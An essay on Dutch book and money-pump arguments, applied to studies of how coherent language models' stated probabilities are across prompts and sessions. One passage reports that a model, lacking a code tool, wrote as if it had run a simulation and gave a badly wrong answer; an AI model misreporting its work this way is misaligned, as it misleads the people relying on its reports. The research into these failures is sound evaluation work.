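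In mathematics, too, a reasonable credence can differ from a safe betting price. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi may reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that it is odd. But the digit could not have been different, so if they price a $1 bet on it strictly between $0 and $1, they are certain to lose to a bookmaker who knows the digit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew suggests counting only losses that occur in every situation the agent thinks possible, which would excuse this person.

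The argument also assumes the package principle, which says that if an agent finds each of several bets acceptable on its own, it will also find them acceptable together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a person who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. This person might risk $2 on either of two bets but would refuse both together, because losing both would mean walking home.

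The bus passenger also violates the premise that value is linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. De Finetti kept the stakes small to make this roughly true, though Ramsey noted that people may not bother with small amounts. The bets could instead be paid in units of utility, but no bookmaker can do that. Even with small stakes, the timing of payments may matter. Someone who sells a ticket collects money now and may pay later, which can be worth more than paying now and perhaps collecting later.

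Finally, the argument assumes that one agent makes all the bets, and that it is irrational to make an avoidable set of bets that loses in every case.

### The argument from guaranteed gains

The philosopher Alan Hájek challenges the inference from a guaranteed loss to irrationality with a mirror-image argument he calls a Czech book. A model with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 could sell both tickets instead of buying them. It would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents. Whenever prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a gain, and prices that obey the laws never allow this. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them.

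Hájek's own solution is to let agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would then buy the two tickets for 50 and 30 cents and make a certain 20 cents. Any agent can now make a sure gain, but only agents whose prices break the laws of probability can be led into a sure loss. A more practical reply is that bookmakers want to make money, so if the bookmaker chooses which side of each bet to take, an agent will get a sure gain only when the bookmaker makes a mistake.

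Many philosophers instead read the Dutch book as exposing an inconsistency, so the loss itself doesn't matter. The two tickets together are certain to pay one dollar, but the model values them at $1.20. Ramsey objected that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". On this reading the Czech book is no defence, because it also shows the model valuing the same thing at two different amounts.

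This is probably the most useful reading for evaluating language models, which rarely lose money of their own. It doesn't cover every case, since a person who doubts a proven theorem need not be valuing anything in two ways. It still needs the package principle, because a person who would pay $2 for either of two bets but not $4 for both has not valued the pair inconsistently.

### What hedging can excuse

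Hedging makes the value of a bet depend on what else the agent owns. Suppose an umbrella seller will have $200 tomorrow if it rains (E) and $100 if it does not, and has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has $200 as when she has $100. For a small bet, her fair price per dollar of stake is

price of E = (credence in E × value of a dollar if E) / (the same product for E + the same product for not-E)

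With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is 1 divided by her wealth. Multiplying this by the probability of each outcome gives 0.5 / 200 = 0.0025 for rain and 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 for no rain, so the price of a bet on rain is 0.0025 / 0.0075 = 1/3. The price of a bet on no rain is 2/3, because that bet pays when she has less money and so works as insurance.

The two prices add to 1, so small bets at those prices cannot form a Dutch book. But an evaluator who read them as credences would conclude she thinks rain unlikely. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that such distortions are a general problem. The probabilities an expert reports can depend on what else the expert stands to gain or lose from the event, as well as on the payments for reporting. They examine three ways of eliciting probabilities, including scoring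 rules, which pay forecasters according to their accuracy.

Now suppose the seller switches to ice cream and will have $100 if it rains and $200 if it does not. Her prices reverse, although her credence in rain is still 0.5.

| Position | Wealth if rain | Wealth if no rain | Price of a bet on rain | Price of a bet on no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the weather | $100 | $100 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
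| Umbrella stall | $200 | $100 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ice-cream stall | $100 | $200 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A trader who deals with her before and after the switch can make a guaranteed profit. While she has the umbrella stall, the trader pays her about $1 for a ticket that pays $3 if it rains. After the switch, the trader sells the ticket back to her for about $2. The trader keeps about $1, a third of the stake, whatever the weather. Her credence never changed, and each trade reduced the risk she faced at the time.

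This excuse works only if the switch surprised the seller. What matters to her is her wealth tomorrow, when the bet pays out. If she knew in the morning that she would be selling ice cream by then, she should have priced the ticket at $2 from the start, and the trader could not have bought it cheaply.

An agent that is hedging can therefore quote prices that differ from its credences, and its prices can clash if its position changes between quotes. But while its position stays fixed, its small-stakes prices for two opposite claims must add up to 1, because the formula divides both products by the same total. This holds for any credence and any smooth utility function, so hedging can't explain prices of 0.7 and 0.5. De Finetti called all prices that allow a Dutch book incoherent, but an evaluator should first check that the agent's position stayed the same.

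Larger bets are harder to interpret because each one significantly changes the agent's wealth. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has $100 whatever the weather and a credence of 0.5 in rain. It will pay at most $38.20 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. An evaluator who asked about the tickets separately might divide each price by 100 and report that the agent's credences add up to only 0.76.

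The agent has made no mistake. Once it has bought the first ticket for $38.20, it has $161.80 if it rains and $61.80 if it does not. The second ticket is now insurance, so the agent will pay up to $61.80 for it. These two prices add up to $100, which is what the pair is worth. The package principle fails here because the agent is hedging, so adding the prices it would pay for each ticket on its own gives the wrong value for the pair.

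But hedging can't push the total above 1. Suppose an agent that dislikes risk will pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on rain and 50 cents for one on no rain, starting from the same position each time. Half of each ticket would be a safer purchase than either whole ticket, so the agent should accept that too. But the two halves cost 60 cents and always pay 50 cents, which is a certain loss. A total above 1 therefore counts against hedging as the explanation, even when the stakes are large.

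### Separate buying and selling prices

An agent can also avoid a Dutch book by naming two prices instead of one. The agent with $100 would pay at most $38.20 for the rain ticket, but would demand at least $61.80 to sell it. De Finetti's theorem assumes that these prices are equal. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of probability that drops this assumption. In his theory, an agent has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each bet, and may refuse to trade at any price between them.

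Such prices can represent an interval credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The cautious player in the urn example thinks the chance of green could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so they would buy a $1 ticket on green for up to 30 cents and sell one for 70 cents or more. The same goes for yellow. The two buying prices add up to 60 cents, but a bookmaker can't exploit this, because the player won't sell at 30 cents. In Walley's theory, an agent avoids a sure loss if at least one set of ordinary probabilities puts the value of every ticket in the range from its buying price to its selling price. Buying prices of 70 cents on recovery and 50 cents on non-recovery fail this test.

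Reducing the stake helps distinguish an interval credence from dislike of risk. With a $1 stake, the agent with $100 and a credence of exactly 0.5 would buy at 49.9 cents and sell at 50.1, so the gap between the two prices almost vanishes. The player facing the urn would still buy at 30 cents and sell at 70, because that gap comes from not knowing the probabilities.

A player who refuses to trade can miss a certain profit. Suppose someone offers the player a ticket on green for 40 cents and then a ticket on yellow for 40 cents. Each costs more than 30 cents, so the player may refuse both and miss a certain profit of 20 cents. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that cases like this show that a rational agent must have single-number credences. An agent that knows both offers are coming can avoid the problem by considering them together, since paying 80 cents for a certain dollar is attractive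 whatever the urn contains. Elga's objection is stronger against an agent that evaluates each offer by itself.

An evaluator who demands a single probability from a model with an interval credence may make the model look incoherent. The model might answer 0.7 for green in one conversation and 0.5 for yellow in another. Both numbers lie within its interval, but they add up to 1.2. If the model would bet at both prices, it would be certain to lose money. If it only picked an acceptable number because the evaluator insisted on one, the question may have caused the apparent incoherence. The evaluator could find out which is true by asking for separate buying and selling prices.

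### Whose bets are they?

Two people who are each coherent can still face a sure loss between them. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 in rain and Ben has 0.4. A bookmaker sells Ann a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents and buys an identical one from Ben for 40 cents. Whether or not it rains, the tickets cancel and the bookmaker keeps 20 cents. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that this sure loss proves only that Ann and Ben disagree. He used the point against arguments that combine one person's bets from different times, since people who change their minds disagree with their earlier selves.

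The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case from William Talbott to show that an agent can be open to a sure loss over time while responding sensibly to her evidence. A woman who ate spaghetti last night is 99 percent sure of it today. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten, and will put the chance at 10 percent because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night for 99 cents now, then buy it back in a year for 10 cents. She would lose 89 cents whatever she ate.

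But some bets made at different times do reveal a problem in an agent's present outlook. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a patient's scan will be clear and 0.8 that the patient will recover if it is. The agent nevertheless plans to lower its credence in recovery to 0.6 if it sees a clear scan. Using a method devised by the philosopher David Lewis, a bookmaker sells it three tickets before the scan:

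- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the scan is clear and the patient recovers
- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if the scan is not clear
- for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the scan is clear

The agent spends 90 cents. If the scan is not clear, it gets back 80 cents. If the scan is clear, it gets 20 cents from the third ticket and sells the first one back to the bookmaker for 60 cents, again 80 in total. It loses 10 cents either way. The bookmaker needs to know the agent's plan in advance, so this argument does not apply to an agent that changes its mind without having planned to.

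A language model that answers the same question in separate conversations is in some ways like Ann and Ben. If it prices a ticket on rain at 60 cents in one conversation and 40 cents in another, a trader can profit from the difference. If the model follows a mixture of rankings, each conversation might still be as coherent as Ann or Ben. But a firm that used the model for all its bets would bear the whole loss, just as Ann and Ben would if they shared a bank account. The firm would do better to average several answers before betting. A Dutch book across conversations is therefore good evidence against the firm's way of using the model. To show that the model is incoherent within a single conversation, the evaluator should build the book from answers given in that conversation, with the same information and the same stakes throughout.

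### Hedging through reported beliefs

People sometimes hedge by misreporting what they believe. Economists often pay participants in experiments both for their decisions in a game and for accurately predicting what other players will do. A player who has made a risky decision can then predict that it will turn out badly, so that if it does, the payment for the prediction makes up for the loss. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether students do this. They paid some groups for both tasks. They paid other groups double for one task picked at random, so that a gain in one task could not make up for a loss in the other.

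Their first experiment found no hedging. A first player could end the game with 10 points each or trust a second player, who could then give both players 14 points or take 17 and leave the first player 7. Trusting the second player while predicting widespread betrayal would have been a hedge. When both the choice and the prediction paid, 16 of 30 students chose to trust, compared with 17 of 30 when only one of them paid. Those who trusted predicted on average that 6.13 of the nine other students would cooperate when both tasks paid, and 6.18 when only one did. However, hedging had only a small benefit in this game, and the opportunity was hard to spot.

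The second experiment made the chance to hedge obvious. Two players each chose X or Y, and earned nothing if they chose the same letter. If they chose different letters, the one with X got 16 points and the one with Y got 14. Each player also predicted the other's choice, and could earn up to 15 points by being both confident and right. Choosing X and confidently predicting Y earned either 31 points or none, while choosing X and confidently predicting X guaranteed at least 15.

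When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 students (32.5 percent) chose a letter and confidently predicted that the other player would choose the same one. When only one task paid, 12 of 74 (16.2 percent) did so. This difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058 and 0.048 in two tests). The students' written comments are stronger evidence. Fifteen of the 40 explained how to hedge, compared with 2 of the 74, and those 15 included 11 of the 13 whose answers seemed to hedge.

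Some students who understood the hedge decided not to use it. A few said they preferred the gamble. Others expected most players to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and predicted X, hoping to earn 29 points. The opportunity to hedge affected this second group's answers even though they didn't hedge themselves. A language model trained on one combined reward for its decisions and its forecasts could face similar incentives, and its stated probabilities might then be poor evidence of its credences.

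Paying for one task at random removed one reason to hedge, but some hedging-like answers remained. Some students were confused, and others chose at random because they could not predict the other player. Four used the random payment itself to hedge. They explained that they wanted to be right in exactly one task, so that they would have a 50 percent chance of being paid whatever the other player did. This makes sense for someone who dislikes ambiguity, for the same reason that Raiffa's coin flip does.

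## Guaranteed losses computed from language models' forecasts

Evaluators rarely let a language model bet on its forecasts, but they can treat its stated probabilities as prices for bets and calculate how much a bookmaker would be guaranteed to win. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this for 15 models, using questions about share prices.

The researchers chose 100 cases, each pairing a company's shares with a trading day in the second half of 2025. They gave the model the previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above) combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They normally asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.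 Across all variants of the task, they collected 365,100 answers.

In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833. A bookmaker with $1 to stake can buy from the model a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell it a third of a ticket on the wide one, where a full ticket pays $1 if the return falls in its range. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the bookmaker keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 1.1 cents.

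The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model therefore probably counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range, and miscounted in at least one session.

### Finding the most profitable bets

With 14 events there are many possible combinations of bets. Andrews and Sarkar found the best one with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. It computes

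guaranteed profit = maximum over stakes of the minimum over outcomes of [sum over events of stake × (payout − stated probability)]

The payout is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The absolute values of the stakes may total at most 1. Without that limit, a bookmaker who had found any Dutch book could increase the guaranteed loss indefinitely by raising the stakes.

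The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked also equals the distance from the model's forecast to the nearest coherent one. In the example, the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities consistent raises those of the narrow ranges by about 0.011 each and lowers that of the wide range by the same amount. Bets at coherent prices gain nothing on average. So if every stated probability is within d of a coherent forecast, stakes totalling $1 can gain at most d dollars on average, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average. The minimax theorem shows that the best bets reach this limit when d is as small as possible. The earlier credences of 0.7 in recovery and 0.5 in non-recovery are each 0.1 too high, so the guaranteed profit is 10 cents per dollar staked.

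*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) had proposed this measure because a score of zero rules out every Dutch book against the stated probabilities. The measure also doesn't require outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could compute guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar from forecasts of single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead.

### What the 15 models lost

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed loss of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. It would have lost at least 0.1 cents in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 1 cent in 6. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost 19.9 cents per dollar, about as much as if it had priced both an event and its complement at 70 cents.

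The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216, while always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but a perfectly coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow.

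Linked questions made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two companies' returns on the same day, a bookmaker's guaranteed profit rose by 0.24 cents per dollar. Part of that rise could have come from the extra questions alone, because a longer list can only give a bookmaker more options, so they also compared sets of eight questions. In the linked sets, four of the questions split a single event into all its parts, while in the other sets those four covered parts of different events. The profit was 0.10 cents higher in the linked sets for two companies, and 0.21 cents higher in a similar comparison for two days.

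The results also depended on how the researchers asked. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the basic task for GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in these experiments.

| Change to the task | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Fell |
| Tell the model to count them itself | Rose sharply |
| Name the company | Rose slightly |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rose sharply |
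| Ask about an event and its complement together | Fell |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Rose |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Fell almost to zero |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Usually rose, at most about tenfold |

Faulty counting is probably one source of the losses, since they fell when the model was given the counts and rose when it was asked for them. The near-zero result for all 14 events shows that the model can make its numbers consistent when it can see them all at once.

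### Separate sessions and shared conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about world events. They gave three models 30 sets of related questions. Ten sets covered an event and its complement, ten worded the same event in two ways, and ten covered six versions of an event, each stricter than the last, so the probabilities should never rise from one version to the next.

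When the researchers asked each question in a separate session, more than half of the sets of related questions allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. When the researchers asked the related questions in one conversation, the share of sets that allowed a Dutch book fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma 4.

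Noise could account for much of the high failure rate across sessions, because Filbry and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted any discrepancy, however small. In one pair of supposedly equivalent questions, the first was whether courts would "block" a postal voting rule and the second was whether they would "strike down" the rule. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen 2.5's answers of 70 and 60 percent could both have been right.

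It is also unclear whether two sessions that disagree are one agent contradicting itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes beliefs that belong to the underlying model, a single conversation or a persona the model adopts. It reports that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, which is a reason to treat conversations separately in some cases. Andrews recommends testing coherence only within one fixed role. The share-price experiments met that standard because every session received the same 60 returns and the same instruction to act as a forecaster.

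Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise their probabilities when given new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In one problem, a sample was initially equally likely to be any of four invented proteins, and the model was given one measurement. The correct probabilities were then 96.7 percent for one protein, 3.3 percent for another and almost nothing for the rest. Gemma 4 put the two leading proteins at 64.3 and 35.7 percent without reasoning, but got the correct figures with reasoning.

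A harder problem had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but couldn't run code. It wrote as if it had run the simulation anyway, and gave a probability of 84.7 percent to a protein whose correct probability was 26.1 percent. With a tool for running code, it answered 26.6 percent. Errors that disappear when the model can run the calculation are unlikely to be hedging.

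Earlier models often failed simpler checks. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models' forecasts against ten rules of probability, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. To allow for noise, they counted a failure only when a violation was at least as bad as giving 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its complement. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the complement check on 58 percent of questions from forecasting websites. It also failed on 56 percent when the two questions meant the same thing, so much of the inconsistency probably had nothing to do with negation. Andrews cites later work in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts reduced such violations, although the training did not target consistency.

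### Imitating authors who disagree

A model could also give clashing probabilities because it learned from people who disagree. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a short theorem about this. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who always asserts a claim and half from an author who always denies it. The believer writes formally 80 percent of the time and the denier 20 percent. After a formal prompt, a model that predicts this text perfectly will put the probability that the believer is writing at

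0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

It will therefore assert the claim with probability 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after an informal one. As with Ann and Ben, a bookmaker can sell a $1 ticket at the higher price and buy one at the lower. Here the bookmaker keeps 60 cents, or 30 cents per dollar staked, whether or not the claim is true. More text from the same two authors would not help, because the model already predicts them perfectly.

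One could object that the model is conditioning correctly, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user chooses the style of a question freely, so the style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. Both points seem right. The model makes no mistake in predicting text, but its predictions are poor estimates of how likely the claim is to be true. Its answers within each style are also coherent.

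The theorem describes pure imitation, but developers train chatbots further before releasing them, so the theorem cannot show how much imitation matters in practice. Dragonevskiy tested four small models on facts and invented scenarios. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 2.4 cents per dollar, below the 5 cents that Dragonevskiy had set in advance as the level worth pursuing. Between Russian yes/no questions and English true/false questions, the average profit ranged from 2.1 to 15.1 cents. That pattern fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only after the planned test had failed, and a model that understood one format less well would also produce it.

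### Could the models have been hedging?

Hedging seems a poor explanation for these results. The models stated probabilities without placing bets, so they had no wealth to protect and no other gain or loss to offset. They also had no opponent who could profit by predicting their answers, and no shared total that would give them a reason to spread those answers.

One of the irrelevant notes came close to supplying a position: it said that the person asking had about 10 percent of their savings in the company. This note made the forecasts less coherent. If the model had been quoting prices to suit this investor, who needs money more if the shares fall, it would have raised its prices for falls and lowered them for rises. But the note was the same in every session, and small-stakes prices for the four ranges still add up to 1 when a position is fixed, as the umbrella seller's prices did. Hedging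 on the investor's behalf could therefore have shifted the forecasts without making them incoherent.

"Hedging" can also mean giving noncommittal answers. Suppose a model's credences in the four ranges are 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16, and it moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.5. The answers become 0.194, 0.356, 0.356 and 0.194, which add up to 1.10, so a bookmaker can profit whatever happens. This habit protects nobody from a loss, so it is not hedging in the sense used here. It also cannot explain every incoherent forecast, because moving an event and its complement towards 0.5 by the same proportion leaves their sum at 1. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, found that the small model Qwen3-4B gave such pairs probabilities adding up to 1.18 on average.

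An interval credence is harder to rule out, because none of these experiments collected separate buying and selling prices. It is less plausible in the share-price task, where the model could count outcomes in 60 returns.

Sampling noise explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for 95 percent of them. This consistency is also evidence against deliberate randomization. They computed profits for the other 14 models from a single pass, so it is unclear how much of the 19.9-cent profit from Mistral's forecasts came from noise. Noise counts against a model on this measure because the guaranteed profit is never below zero, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

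Context effects have stronger support. GPT-OSS-120B's losses increased most when the person asking added a note expressing optimism about the shares or a "gut" feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. A remark about a phone battery at 70 percent also made its forecasts less coherent. An anchor like this can make forecasts incoherent by pulling every answer towards the same number. If a model would otherwise say 0.20 for an event and 0.80 for its complement, moving each a tenth of the way towards 0.70 gives 0.25 and 0.79, which add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

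The imitation theorem does not easily explain these note effects, because each note stayed the same across all 14 questions and a perfect imitator of coherent authors would be coherent within any one context. Imitation could still contribute if different wordings of the question, such as "falls in" and "does not fall in", suggest different authors. It more plausibly explains clashes between languages and formats than the basic share-price results, where miscounting seems more likely.

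### What averaging can remove

Averaging repeated answers removes random variation around a stable centre. In an example from Imel and Qi, a model's answers about an event and about its complement are each 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, independently of each other. Both average 0.5, so the averages add up to 1. But a single pair adds up to 0.4 a quarter of the time and to 1.6 another quarter, so a user who asks each question only once is still exposed to a loss.

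Averaging can never make the guaranteed profit larger than the average profit from the separate passes, because the measure is a distance to a convex set. Averaging helped only modestly for GPT-OSS-120B, because its forecasts varied little between passes. Averaging repeated samples also didn't stop the three small models that Imel and Qi tested from contradicting themselves. The contradiction between a claim and its complement was two to ten times as large as the effect of rewording the claim.

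Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated variation from stable incoherence in seven recent models. Potash asked each model for the probability of an event both directly and in parts. For example, a model might say that a news source has a 0.6 chance of being careful, and that its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The model should give the report an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Potash worded some of the questions in three ways to see whether a mismatch between the direct answer and the calculated one persisted.

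GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger mismatches, both averaging about 6.5 points for probabilities near 50 percent. GLM's mismatches mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Much of Gemini's incoherence stayed the same in all three wordings, so asking again would not remove it. This difference between the two models is uncertain because the plausible ranges for their stable incoherence overlap.

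Averaging over contexts can remove prompt effects that remain when one prompt is repeated. In the two-author example, a thousand answers to formal prompts would still average 0.8, while an equal mix of formal and informal prompts would average 0.5. This works only if the evaluator knows which features of the prompt to vary and varying them shifts the answers in opposite directions. If a note in the prompt raised the model's probability for every event, its effect would remain however many times the prompt was repeated.

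An evaluator can also make a pair of answers agree. If a model gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.48 to its complement, averaging 0.70 with 1 − 0.48 gives 0.61 for the claim and leaves 0.39 for the complement. Imel and Qi applied this repair in simulations where models repeatedly updated their forecasts after receiving one another's. By the end, the repaired forecasts were more accurate than those from the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions to make them more consistent. Its consistency improved on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on the other rules nor its accuracy improved reliably.

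## Money pumps and choosing without a settled preference

A money pump tests whether an agent's preferences are coherent by using a losing sequence of trades, much as a Dutch book tests its probabilities with a losing set of bets. Philosophers mostly agree that cyclic preferences expose an agent to a money pump, but they disagree about agents with no settled preference between two options.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) adapts a 1955 example about a job offer. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in title is worth slightly lower pay. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because the pay difference between those two is large.

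The candidate starts with A. The dean charges $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate prefers the new contract each time, but ends up with the original one and $60 less.

A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this loss. They can see that if they take B, they will then swap it for A and will have paid $60 in total. They would rather stop at C, having paid only $20.

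Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore designed a pump that also works on agents who look ahead. With the three contracts, it could run as follows. The candidate again holds A. The dean makes three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as the candidate accepts one:

- pay $20 and keep A
- swap A for B at no charge
- swap A for C at no charge

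The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, which they would accept because they prefer C to A. Refusing the swap for B would therefore mean getting C, so they would take B. Refusing to pay at the start would then mean getting B, and they would rather pay $20 to keep A. So they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

### Trades that no preference forbids

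The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg or taking one away would not give them a preference. This person has incomplete preferences, with a gap between the egg and the album.

Suppose the person owns the egg. A trader offers the album in exchange for it, and then offers to return the egg if the owner gives back the album and pays $1. The owner might accept both trades, since neither goes against a preference. But together they leave the owner with the same egg and a dollar less.

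The professor's preferences required every trade, whereas the egg owner's only permit them. If the owner flips a coin to decide each trade, they lose the dollar only a quarter of the time. The trader may also end up having only swapped an album for an egg. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone. But he thinks that someone who knows both offers in advance and accepts them has made an irrational sequence of choices.

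### Thornley's argument and policy

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless they maximize expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in one way the agent cares about and no worse in any other. AI safety researchers have often claimed that such theorems exist and concluded that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility.

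John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity. Their theorem doesn't show what an agent loses by violating those conditions. Dutch book theorems constrain credences rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences.

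Money pumps might fill this gap in the argument, but they rest on further assumptions about how agents choose. Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions rely on it, although his money pump against cyclic preferences does not.

Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An owner who has swapped the egg for the album has turned down the egg, so under this policy they refuse the egg minus $1. Refusing leaves them no worse off by their own standards, since they do not prefer the egg minus $1 to the album.

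The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it looks ahead. Suppose, for example, that the policy ruled out the album as worse than the egg and left only a third item that is worse than the album. By transitivity, the third item would also be worse than the egg. Everything available after the first trade would then be worse than the egg, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept the egg.

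### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson argues that the egg should not affect the second decision. Once the owner holds the album, they can no longer keep the egg for free, so having given it up is a sunk cost. He thinks a choice should depend only on the options that are still available, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. On this view, accepting the egg minus $1 is not irrational when the offer comes. The mistake was the first swap, which a cautious owner would have refused because it created a risk of loss with no chance of anything they preferred to the egg.

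He then shows that this caution leads to a loss in a different sequence of offers. The owner again starts with the egg and knows all four offers in advance.

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | Keep the egg |

At offer 4, the owner might choose either the egg or the album minus $1. A cautious owner would accept the album at offer 3, because refusing could leave them with the album minus $1 and could not get them anything they prefer to the album. At offer 2, they then choose between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave them with the egg minus $2 and could not get them anything they prefer to the egg minus $1. So they accept offer 1 and pay a dollar for an egg they could have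 kept for free.

Thornley's policy would prevent this loss. An owner who refuses offer 1 must also refuse offer 2, because the egg minus $2 is worse than the egg minus $1. They can then accept or refuse the album. If they refuse it, they must also refuse the album minus $1, so they keep the egg.

The disagreement therefore depends on separability, which *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies as the critical assumption behind these pumps. Some critics of Gustafsson find his precaution unnecessary, since an agent can enter a risky situation and then make the harmless choice. Gustafsson replies that this objection works only if abandoning the harmless choice would be irrational when the time came, and under separability it would not be.

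Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley's main concern is what advanced AI systems will do. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid these losses whether or not rationality requires it to use that memory.

### Is completeness a reasonable assumption?

Gustafsson argues that complete preferences only require an agent to have a way to rank any two options when it compares them. The agent doesn't need an existing opinion about every pair, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum it can work out. A language model could likewise have complete preferences without ever having considered most pairs.

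Adding a dollar to one of two options would settle the choice for an agent that is indifferent between them, but might not for an agent with a gap in its preferences. Other defenders of completeness overlook this difference when they argue that only behaviour matters and that an agent which chooses arbitrarily between two options is in effect indifferent.

A better objection is that an agent with a single gap would behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximizer if it followed Thornley's policy. Thornley accepts this, but replies that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently from a maximizer.

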